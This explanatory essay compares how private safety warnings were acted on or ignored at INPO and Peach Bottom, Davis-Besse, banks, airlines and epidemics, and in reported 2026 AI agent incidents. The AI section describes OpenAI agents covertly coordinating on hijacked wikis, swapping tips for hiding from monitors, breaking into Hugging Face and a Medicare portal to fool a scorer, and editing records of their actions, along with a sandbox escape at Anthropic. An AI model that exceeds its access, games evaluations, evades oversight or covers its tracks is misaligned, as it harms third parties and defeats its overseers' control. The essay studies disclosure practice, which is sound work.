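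INPO also inspects each plant about every two years. A team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other plants watches operators and maintenance crews at work and compares what it sees with INPO's own criteria, which go beyond legal requirements. The team's leaders present the findings to the company's top executives, and INPO gives the plant a confidential grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

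INPO hides its grades from the public but shows them to the company's peers, whereas in aviation NASA hides the name of the pilot who reports a mistake. Chief executives must attend INPO's meeting on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees described INPO's president showing the executives each company's latest results by name. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

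Insurance adds a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, insures their plants against damage. In 1984 it made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of cover at Peach Bottom. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill later reported that the insurer also used INPO's ratings to set premiums. The NRC requires plants to carry cover for on-site damage and raised the required amount in 1987, according to the NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (1988), so a utility cannot avoid the penalty by going without insurance.

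### Peach Bottom

INPO's methods normally leave no public record. The main exception is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, which owned it jointly with several other utilities. On 11 January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a letter marked "private and confidential" to the head of a special committee of the company's directors. It set out three years of warnings, with extracts from INPO's evaluations attached. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January.

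| Date | INPO, in private | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds performance declining | |
| December 1985 | Grades the plant 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Criticizes management and fines the company $200,000 |
| October 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | Grades the plant 5 again | |
| January 1988 | Writes to the directors | Receives the letter from the company |

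INPO's inspectors had identified the underlying problem early. After the 1984 visit, they told the chief executive that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, partly because they expected head office to overrule them. Pate wrote in January 1986 that standards were "unacceptably low". The executives were so defensive at the following meeting that he sent another letter. In April he met the chief executive and chief operating officer privately about an error with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. He complained that the company had not trained its operators on similar mistakes at other plants.

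The NRC also fined the company that June for errors by licensed operators, which it attributed to inattention and complacency. In November the agency's chairman and its top staff official met privately with the chief executive to express concern.

The company responded by hiring six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers reported operators' bad behavior to the company, saw no improvement and went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the agency ordered both reactors to shut down. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) attributes the order to inattentive operators and to managers' failure to identify and correct the problem. The company's own interviews contained worse allegations, of video games, paper-ball fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

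INPO's private pressure had failed for more than two years. Its inspectors had seen weak supervision, but Pate's chronology does not suggest that they knew about the sleeping. They had even improved the plant's grade less than five months before the shutdown. Shift workers supplied the decisive evidence, and the agency that acted on it had the legal power to close the plant.

INPO was more effective afterwards. Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan dealt mainly with the operators, and its executives said the problems did not extend to head office. Pate told the directors' committee in August 1987 that the company's approach to running reactors had not changed. The NRC was also sceptical of the plan, so the executives heard the same criticism from both. INPO inspected again in September and found many of the old faults. When its team presented the results of a further visit to head office,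 the chief executive asked why they were telling him about these problems when he had just reorganized the company.

In his January letter, Pate called the conduct at Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers, while nobody at head office appeared to have faced consequences. He asked the company to give the letter to every director, the plant's co-owners, the insurer and senior NRC officials. INPO did not go to the regulator itself, but a company that refused such a request would have had to explain why.

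Austin wrote in his covering letter that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, on 3 February, after the report became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). By the time the NRC's commissioners met to discuss restarting the plant, the company had a new chairman and chief executive, Joseph Paquette. The first reactor restarted in the spring of 1989, after being shut down for two years.

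It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. The shutdown was costing the company money every day, and state officials were challenging its attempt to charge customers for replacement electricity, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987). *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) describes the penalties that the NRC's staff proposed in mid-1988 for the company and the operators on shift. But those measures gave the executives little reason to blame themselves. INPO added a detailed case against head office, made by people who ran reactors for a living, and took it to the directors, who could replace the executives. Publication probably made the case impossible for the directors to ignore, so Peach Bottom is weak evidence that private warnings work on their own.

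### Hostages of each other

Rees argued that nuclear companies took private criticism seriously because an accident at one plant would hurt all of them. They had already seen this after Three Mile Island, when the NRC paused new operating licences and ordered expensive changes at plants that were not at fault, and public support for nuclear power fell. A description of INPO in the NRC's files gives the same reason for the utilities' unusual decision to let an outside body pressure them. The Price-Anderson Act adds to this shared interest by requiring every reactor owner to contribute to the damages if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers.

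Rees thought it also helped that the industry was small and that many of its managers, including INPO's first two presidents, had served in the Navy's reactor programme. Utilities in the 1980s were also mostly regional monopolies, so a company lost no customers by admitting a fault to a neighbour. Banks and airlines do compete, but competition can't be the complete explanation, since United Airlines would have lost little by telling TWA about the confusing approach to Dulles.

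The theory explains why other owners cared about Peach Bottom better than it explains why Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, should have listened to them. A badly run company bears only part of the cost of an accident but keeps all the money and effort it saves by not improving. Shame is supposed to make up the difference, but for several years it failed to move Philadelphia Electric's executives. Rees recognized this limit and argued that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC, which could punish a company that ignored its peers. Bill Reilly, who led the Deepwater Horizon commission, likewise said a similar body for the oil industry would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

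Nuclear start-ups may test the argument, because several are reluctant to join INPO, according to Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. An accident at a start-up's reactor would hurt the established owners as much as one at Peach Bottom would have, but those owners cannot expel or shame a company that never joined. They would have to rely on insurers, customers or the NRC to make membership a condition of doing business.

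### How much better the plants became

American reactors have improved a great deal since INPO began. In 1980 they generated 56% of the electricity they could have produced, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. The share was 58% in 1985, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and it has usually been above 90% since. By the industry's count, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year in the 1990s. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

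Jeff Place of INPO gave the utilities' own teams most of the credit in American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Other causes also contributed. After the accident, the NRC required better training, control rooms and emergency procedures, and put its own inspectors permanently at every plant. Owners closed about ten reactors between 1989 and 1998, several of them poor performers, which raised the average without making any plant better. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in a 2012 study that selling plants into competitive electricity markets and combining them under fewer owners increased output by about 10%.

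These influences are difficult to separate because every operator belonged to INPO, which leaves no similar plants outside it for comparison. The timing helps a little. Output barely rose in INPO's first five years, when many plants were closed for changes the NRC had ordered, but emergency shutdowns were already falling. INPO collected and circulated reports about these shutdowns, so their decline is more likely to be an effect of its work than the higher output of the 1990s. Output is also a poor measure of safety, since a company can keep a plant running by postponing an inspection.

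### The hole at Davis-Besse

People who live near a reactor cannot see its INPO grade. Researchers cannot check whether low grades predict accidents, though Federal Reserve economists ran a similar test on CAMELS ratings. In 1984 the consumer group Public Citizen asked for some of INPO's reports on plant events, which INPO had voluntarily given to the NRC on condition that the agency keep them confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* that agencies may withhold commercial information that a firm volunteers if the firm would not normally make it public.

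INPO defends confidentiality by arguing that inspectors and plant staff speak more freely in private. The Peach Bottom letter supports this, since its author would probably not have called a member's head office "lethargic and defensive" in a document meant for newspapers. But the letter had its greatest effect after it became public.

The NRC had been worried about cracks in the lids of reactors like Davis-Besse's and wanted an inspection by the end of 2001. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, resisted but agreed to shut down on 16 February 2002, six weeks before its planned refuelling, according to the campaign group NIRS (2002). In March workers found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the high-pressure water.

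An NRC official said the agency would have closed the plant at once if it had known about the hole, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the extra weeks largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. There had been signs inside the plant for years. Rust and boric acid, a coolant additive, clogged the filters of air monitors so quickly that workers had to change them every other day.

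The corrosion spread for several years, so INPO's inspectors must have visited at least once during that time, and they did not stop it. They should have been good at finding this kind of fault, because it involved managers who tolerated a recurring problem. Rees's theory does not help much here either, because FirstEnergy's peers had every reason to care about the hole but didn't know it was there.

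Publishing INPO's grades might not have helped. The NRC already published its own assessments of each plant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, the agency announced in April 2002 that Davis-Besse was among the country's best performers, on the same day that it reported how badly corrosion had reduced the plant's safety margins. A good grade from INPO would have been as misleading as Washington Mutual's rating of 2.

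## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and who was told

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) turned a German wiki into a message board, got into an Australian government portal and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. These were misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acts against what its developer or user intended. Owners of American nuclear reactors must report serious malfunctions to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but OpenAI had no comparable duty under US law. It largely decided for itself whom to tell, and in all three cases somebody else told the public first.

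| | German wiki | Australian portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start | 24 May | 18 June | 11 July |
| Earliest known sign that OpenAI noticed | 21 June, visits from its network | 12 August, entry in its records | 19 July, security alert |
| Affected party notices | June | 11 September | Week of 13 July |
| Public learns | 4 September | 24 September | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) |
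| Who told the public first | Outside researchers and Reuters | Australia's prime minister | Hugging Face |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, did not know which AI model was behind it, and had reported it to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let programs log in to an account, and to review recent activity. Hugging Face issued this public alarm while still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

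*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. On 20 July staff connected it to the break-in, and a day later the company told Hugging Face and the public that its own agents were responsible.

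OpenAI moved quickly once it knew, but it conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) that the delay came earlier. In late May an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out a piece of internal software. Security staff opened an incident the next day, repaired the software and removed exposed credentials, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents talking to one another. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

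OpenAI treated the outage, which was a near miss, as an ordinary security fault. As at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, some people had seen the dangerous behaviour while others were responsible for responding to it. Bert Dunn had warned Babcock & Wilcox in writing and in strong terms, whereas OpenAI did not say whether its May team had tried to warn anyone. The company said it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs.

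OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the same day as the blog post. Forlini noted that OpenAI wrote in the report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post that they "should have". OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it was using by late August, which checks models' written reasoning, would have caught the relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had an earlier form of this monitoring in July but had not run it on these tests.

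According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised the report in July without giving a date. Five weeks is not slow for a detailed account of a complicated attack, and staff had described some of it at a security conference on 5 August. But by 12 August OpenAI's security team had also recorded the intrusion into the Australian portal, and people inside the company reportedly knew about the wiki. The 26 August post did not mention either. It did disclose "rare cases" in which agents had found side channels for working together during training, and illustrated them with a hypothetical web address.

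### The outside investigation

OpenAI also asked two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July. In it, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

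Their 91-page analysis, published alongside OpenAI's own, corrected journalists' common account that the agents had stolen the answers to a cybersecurity test. Forlini reported that the agents had found a way to produce answers within hours of meeting on the message board, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to convince the automated scorer that they had earned the answers. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined the attack. Some edited the records of their own actions.

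These findings came from about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, that included the agents' private reasoning. METR called this unusual access "an excellent precedent". Without it, outsiders would have had only OpenAI's explanation of why its agents did this.

But the investigators could not establish who at OpenAI had known what. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they agreed, at the company's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures went, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. The period they examined left out late May, when the internal team saw the warning signs, and the days after 13 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

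In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, who teaches responsible AI at the University of Montreal, pointed to the groups' reliance on OpenAI for future access. That worry is fair, but the report's unflattering detail suggests that dependence did not make the investigators timid within their brief. The narrow brief did more harm than the dependence. The Senate subcommittee that studied Washington Mutual could subpoena internal emails, but nobody outside OpenAI had used a comparable power to publish the company's internal messages from May and June.

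### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In late August, researchers led by Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, came across it while searching the internet for traces of agents acting without permission. They found roughly 17,000 posts in which agents had swapped answers to timed tasks and tips for hiding from human monitors. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

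Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on 4 September. The reporters drew on the researchers' report and on people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day but did not say when it had learned of it, and the published accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile.

| Source | What it reported about OpenAI's knowledge |
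|---|---|
| Nightingale's researchers | Visitors on OpenAI's San Francisco network browsed the wiki from 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day |
| People who spoke to Reuters | Officials had known for weeks by 4 September and kept it quiet |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Agents had communicated through side channels in training (no mention of the wiki) |
| OpenAI, 5 September | It had not disclosed the incident, which it considered similar to misalignment it had already described |
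| The Next Web | Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI did not |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives the dates of the visits and puts the first post on 24 May. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* states flatly that OpenAI had missed the activity. OODA Loop's *OpenAI agent swarm exposes a blind spot in AI containment* attributes a similar view to the researchers, that the agents had used the wiki without OpenAI's knowledge. Yet the same researchers inferred from the visits that employees had probably found the site and shut the agents down.

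Most of these claims can be true at once. Agents could have posted for four weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed. An engineer could then have found the wiki in June and stopped the run without telling senior staff, who learned of it during the review that followed the Hugging Face breach. This would fit OpenAI's admission that warning signs from late May did not reach the responsible leaders. The claim that only outsiders found the activity is hard to believe, because the visits and the sudden stop would then have to be a coincidence. But the visits show only that somebody using OpenAI's network knew, not how senior that person was.

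More seriously, four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had then wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that report. The point about the wiki is reasonable, but the company could have published a separate notice.

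DseWiki's moderator had known since June that something was wrong and had begun deleting pages. The agents responded by setting up backups, and the moderator spent hours cleaning up without an explanation. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that several groups had traced the same activity to other sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up for school pupils and link-shortening services at two universities. One researcher counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said that OpenAI had not contacted him. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said that it was still notifying those its models had affected in less significant ways.

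Little of this was dangerous to the wikis' readers, and Reuters compared it to spam. The site owners needed to know so they could block the posts, and other AI developers needed to know because their agents might behave the same way. A short notice in June would have been enough for both. It would also have given Hugging Face, a popular site for AI researchers, a reason to watch for agents from OpenAI's tests, though a notice about unwanted wiki posts might not have led anyone to expect a break-in.

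OpenAI told Reuters for the 9 September story that its wider review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". At 9.42 a.m. San Francisco time that day, the company had emailed an Australian agency about the Medicare portal. The statement was accurate, since the Australian intrusion was much smaller, but readers would probably not have guessed from it that OpenAI knew an agent had got into a government system.

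### The email about Medicare

The statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government said the agent had reached no personal information.

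On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct how the news spread. The table gives Australian dates and adds three steps from press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past test and training runs |
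| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | They start testing whether the weakness is real, and their chief alerts other technology executives |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency |
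| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

The intrusion stayed out of the news for 98 days. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find it and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the remaining 14.

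OpenAI found the intrusion during the review it began after the Hugging Face breach, which it couldn't hide. Without that review, it might never have noticed the intrusion. It later said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors delayed their memorandum for a similar reason, to gather more evidence. That reason is weaker in the Australian case, because the agency could have closed the hole without knowing why the agent broke in. During those four weeks, anyone else who found the hole could have used it.

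The five-paragraph email went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. It disclosed that an OpenAI model had read internal files and offered a briefing with evidence. But it called the matter a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff handled it like the usual tips, spending the next working day checking whether the weakness existed. Even the first message to the agency's executives mentioned only "a potential vulnerability", which would not have suggested to them that an AI system had already read internal files.

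Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reported that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the offer. Gallagher said the government was not confident about what the agent had done until that day's briefing. Emailing the wrong address is a poor way to report an intrusion, but the agency could have asked on 11 September for the briefing.

Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, early that month and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the incident. Altman might not have known about it, but that would again be a problem inside OpenAI, because news that a company's product had entered a foreign government's computers should reach the chief executive within a month.

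Albanese announced the breach after speaking to Altman by telephone while both were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He said the company had taken "way too long", according to the Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. Their silence did the public little harm, because the data were statistics that the government has since published, and nobody outside the agency could have done anything to protect themselves. The agency had closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems before the announcement.

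The announcement led to an inquiry that was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies had not detected the agent. OpenAI apologized on 29 September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The government also set up a taskforce and used the case to argue for an AI safety law in 2027. These steps would have been unlikely if the email had led only to a quiet repair, as most tips to that inbox presumably do.

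### What other governments had

California has required developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the law covers a short list of severe harms and leaves out safety tests like the one OpenAI was running. OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities about the breach, but did not say which ones or when. The state's attorney general later opened an investigation.

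The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. The date matters because EU law sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and because it would show whether the Commission learned of the incident from OpenAI or from Reuters. If OpenAI filed the report in July or August, European officials kept the incident confidential for weeks. Officials would have learned nothing from a report filed after 4 September that they could not have read in the news.

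Regnier said that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. The Commission's AI Office also knew of an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, but had no formal report on it. Without one, the office had no written commitment from the company that officials could check later.

After the Hugging Face breach, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of any similar cases, and Ryan said the company had refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The missing date makes that impossible to judge. But Ryan and Casar's letter shows that the wiki stayed secret even though legislators asked the right question, because they could not force a reply.

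### A research question

OpenAI explained why it had stayed silent about the wiki in a post on X on 5 September. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", it wrote, and it said it had communicated such findings in research publications, including the documents that accompany new models. The Hugging Face incident went through the normal procedure for security incidents because it had affected the security of two companies. OpenAI added that neither it nor the rest of the industry had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that caused no such harm.

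This explains some of what happened. Researchers often see models misbehave in tests, and a public notice for every case would bury the serious ones, as FDA reviewers once found with device malfunctions. The explanation also fits OpenAI's quick disclosure of its role at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that OpenAI had signed an EU code with reporting deadlines, but agreed that a wiki full of agents' posts did not clearly fit any of the code's categories.

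That explanation does not account for the incident in Australia, where an agent entered another organisation's computers without permission. OpenAI's security team recorded that incident, and by the company's own distinction it should have followed the faster route. Treating something as research also does not explain why the company left the wiki out of its publications, including its post of 26 August, because OpenAI said it reported such things in that kind of document.

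OpenAI promised on 5 September to publish a framework for reporting misalignment within weeks. By mid-September it had introduced one for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, including those in which models acted without authorization, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight, the Associated Press reported. The wiki would have qualified on all three counts. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

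OpenAI voluntarily disclosed far more than any law had obtained from it. But most of the cases were at least three and a half months old when they became public, so they were more useful to researchers than to people the agents had affected. Outsiders also cannot tell how many cases OpenAI examined and left out. Its retrospective review covered billions of runs, and the company decides what counts as an incident. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that US transparency laws would not have covered these events.

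### Anthropic, Meta and the rest

Other developers had similar incidents. In April a researcher at Anthropic challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then went further than asked and found a way to reach the wider internet. Anthropic disclosed this publicly, although its researcher had invited the escape. When OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach in July, KQED counted the two companies as the only leading developers to have made a containment failure public. By early September, Mission Local reported, the public had also learned that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' working systems.

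Companies that disclose nothing therefore look better in the public record. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed no such failures by late July. Their agents may have behaved better, their staff may not have looked for failures, or the companies may have kept quiet about what they found. A customer who compared the companies by published incidents would have made the same mistake as a surgeon who compared Ethicon's staplers with Medtronic's in the FDA's public database.

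One existing arrangement avoids some of this by pooling cases. In May, the month agents started posting on the wiki, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied non-public information and access to their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. Readers could have learned, two months before the Hugging Face breach, that agents at leading companies were already doing such things. But the warning was about agents in general, so Services Australia could not have learned from it that it needed to check its portal.

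## What made confidential warnings get acted on or ignored

METR's warning about AI agents was too general for an Australian agency to use. In most of the other cases, the people who held a private warning knew far more, often the exact runway, valve or type of loan. The last column of the table gives the time from the date in the second column to the harm, and from that same date to the day the public learned of the warning.

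| Case | Who held the warning | How specific | How far it got | Private action | How the public learned | Delay to harm / to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual | Examiners, 2005 | Named the loans and weak checks, but rated the bank sound | Regional director | Yearly findings, two informal agreements in 2008 | Inquiries, 2010 | 3 years / 5 years |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Examiners, November 2021 | Named faults in cash planning, but missed the interest-rate danger until late | Federal Reserve Board | Findings, unfinished memorandum | Federal Reserve's review, 2023 | 16 months / 18 months |
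| TWA Flight 514 | United Airlines, October 1974 | Runway and altitude | United, possibly the FAA | Notice to United's crews | NTSB report, 1975 | 6 weeks / about a year |
| Reagan National | Tower controllers, 2013 | Route and runway | FAA's charting office | None on the route | NTSB, 2025 | Nearly 12 years / the same |
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA staff, December 2018 | 15 crashes, on a weak assumption | Head of Seattle office | Schedule for a fix | Newspaper, July 2019 | 14 weeks / 7 months |
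| SARS | Guangdong officials, January 2003 | New pneumonia | Provincial health department | Unclear | Email to specialists, then official count | Under way / 2 weeks |
| Ebola, 2014 | WHO specialists, March 2014 | Danger signs, then a proposal to declare an emergency | Director-general | Diplomacy | WHO's declaration | Under way / 4½ months |
| COVID-19 | China's leaders, 14 January 2020 | Probable pandemic | National leaders | Confidential preparations | Official announcement | Under way / 6 days |
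| Surgical staplers | FDA, 2001 | Each malfunction, by model | FDA reviewers | Exemption ended, 2019 | Kaiser Health News, 2019 | Under way / 18 years |
| Three Mile Island | Babcock & Wilcox engineers, November 1977 | The mistake and the remedy | Customer department | None | Accident inquiry, 1979 | 17 months / 2 years |
| Peach Bottom | INPO, December 1984 | Managers' failings | Chief executive, then directors | Letters, low grades | Letter became public, 1988 | No accident / 3 years |
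| Hugging Face | OpenAI team, May 2026 | Agents' behaviour, not their target | Not the leaders in charge | None known | OpenAI's report, August 2026 | 6 weeks / 3 months |
| German wiki | Someone on OpenAI's network, June 2026 | The site itself | Unclear | Posts stopped | Reuters, September 2026 | Under way / 11 weeks |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's security team, August 2026 | The system entered | Australian agency | Portal closed | Prime minister, September 2026 | Already done / 6 weeks |

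Almost every row involves harm because of selection bias, so a feature shared by every row might be just as common among warnings that worked. Comparing people who had similar information but acted differently is more informative.

### Unread data and noise

Reagan National is the clearest case of records that nobody had analysed. The FAA held more than three years of radar data on close encounters. Counting the encounters was not hard, since within six weeks of the collision the NTSB had done it and broadcasters such as Michigan Public (2025) were reporting the total. The FDA also left its stapler summaries largely unexamined, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only when it reviewed old runs.

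This explanation does not fit most of the cases in the table. At Washington Mutual, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), Babcock & Wilcox, Peach Bottom and WHO, someone had read the evidence and described the danger in writing. Even at Reagan National, the controllers had identified the place where the aircraft later collided.

Irrelevant evidence can hide relevant evidence. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Wohlstetter (1962) asked why the United States was so unprepared for Japan's attack when its intelligence officers could read Japanese codes. She concluded that the true signals had arrived among many others that pointed elsewhere, and that only the attack showed which ones mattered.

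Supervisors can create this kind of noise themselves. In *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell* (2023), Newell told Congress that SVB's examiners had "focused on the noise and missed the signal". Newell is a bank lawyer and a fellow at an industry group, though he testified in his own name. He counted two findings on liquidity and none on interest rates among the examiners' 12 most urgent. The examiners had not ranked the rest, so managers could reasonably have started with the oldest, which concerned computer systems.

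Air traffic control has the same problem. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cited research estimating that 81% to 87% of controllers' automatic conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. In the half hour before the collision, an alert was audible in the background of 18 tower transmissions. The controller still responded to the last alert in about six seconds, so alarm fatigue is a poor explanation for the accident.

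Noise also doesn't explain why warnings about the 737 MAX and Three Mile Island weren't acted on in time. The FAA had a single document that estimated how many 737 MAX crashes to expect, and Bert Dunn's memo, written before the Three Mile Island accident, called his remedy mandatory.

### What hindsight adds

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an obscure historical episode had ended judged that ending more likely than people who did not know, even when asked to ignore what they knew. In *Hindsight bias* he credits Wohlstetter's book as a strong influence. FORRT's record of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a success in 2021 with 890 participants and two failures, one of them in 2025.

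The published files encourage hindsight bias, whatever the size of its effect. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its SVB review acknowledges that staff wrote the review with the benefit of hindsight. Newell complains that the Federal Reserve released the examination papers that bore on the failure and withheld those on other subjects, so readers see the relevant warnings without the other issues examiners were handling and can't tell how the examiners divided their time.

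One safeguard is to check whether anyone described the danger in writing beforehand and asked for a particular step. The warnings at Babcock & Wilcox, Reagan National, WHO and Peach Bottom pass this test. The SVB examiners' warnings pass it on cash planning but not on interest-rate risk, which the examiners barely mentioned until four months before the bank failed. The FAA's estimate for the MAX is harder to judge because it predicted crashes but implied a low risk during the months needed for the fix.

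### People who knew and people who could act

At Babcock & Wilcox, the engineers who understood the danger could not write to customers. One team saw OpenAI's agents misbehave in May, and a different team handled the outage in July. At Reagan National, controllers had an informal working group but no official channel. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that helicopter operators had also raised concerns. Homendy noted that the GAO had called in 2021 for a way for the FAA and operators around Washington to exchange information. The airport still had no formal process when the aircraft collided.

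Flight 514 may belong with these cases because of how the FAA handled warnings, rather than because one airline kept silent. According to NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the FAA learned of the United crew's near miss, but no accepted method existed for spreading the news quickly to other airlines. FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the clearance. According to US Deadly Events, the NTSB rejected this because several organisations had pointed out the problem for years.

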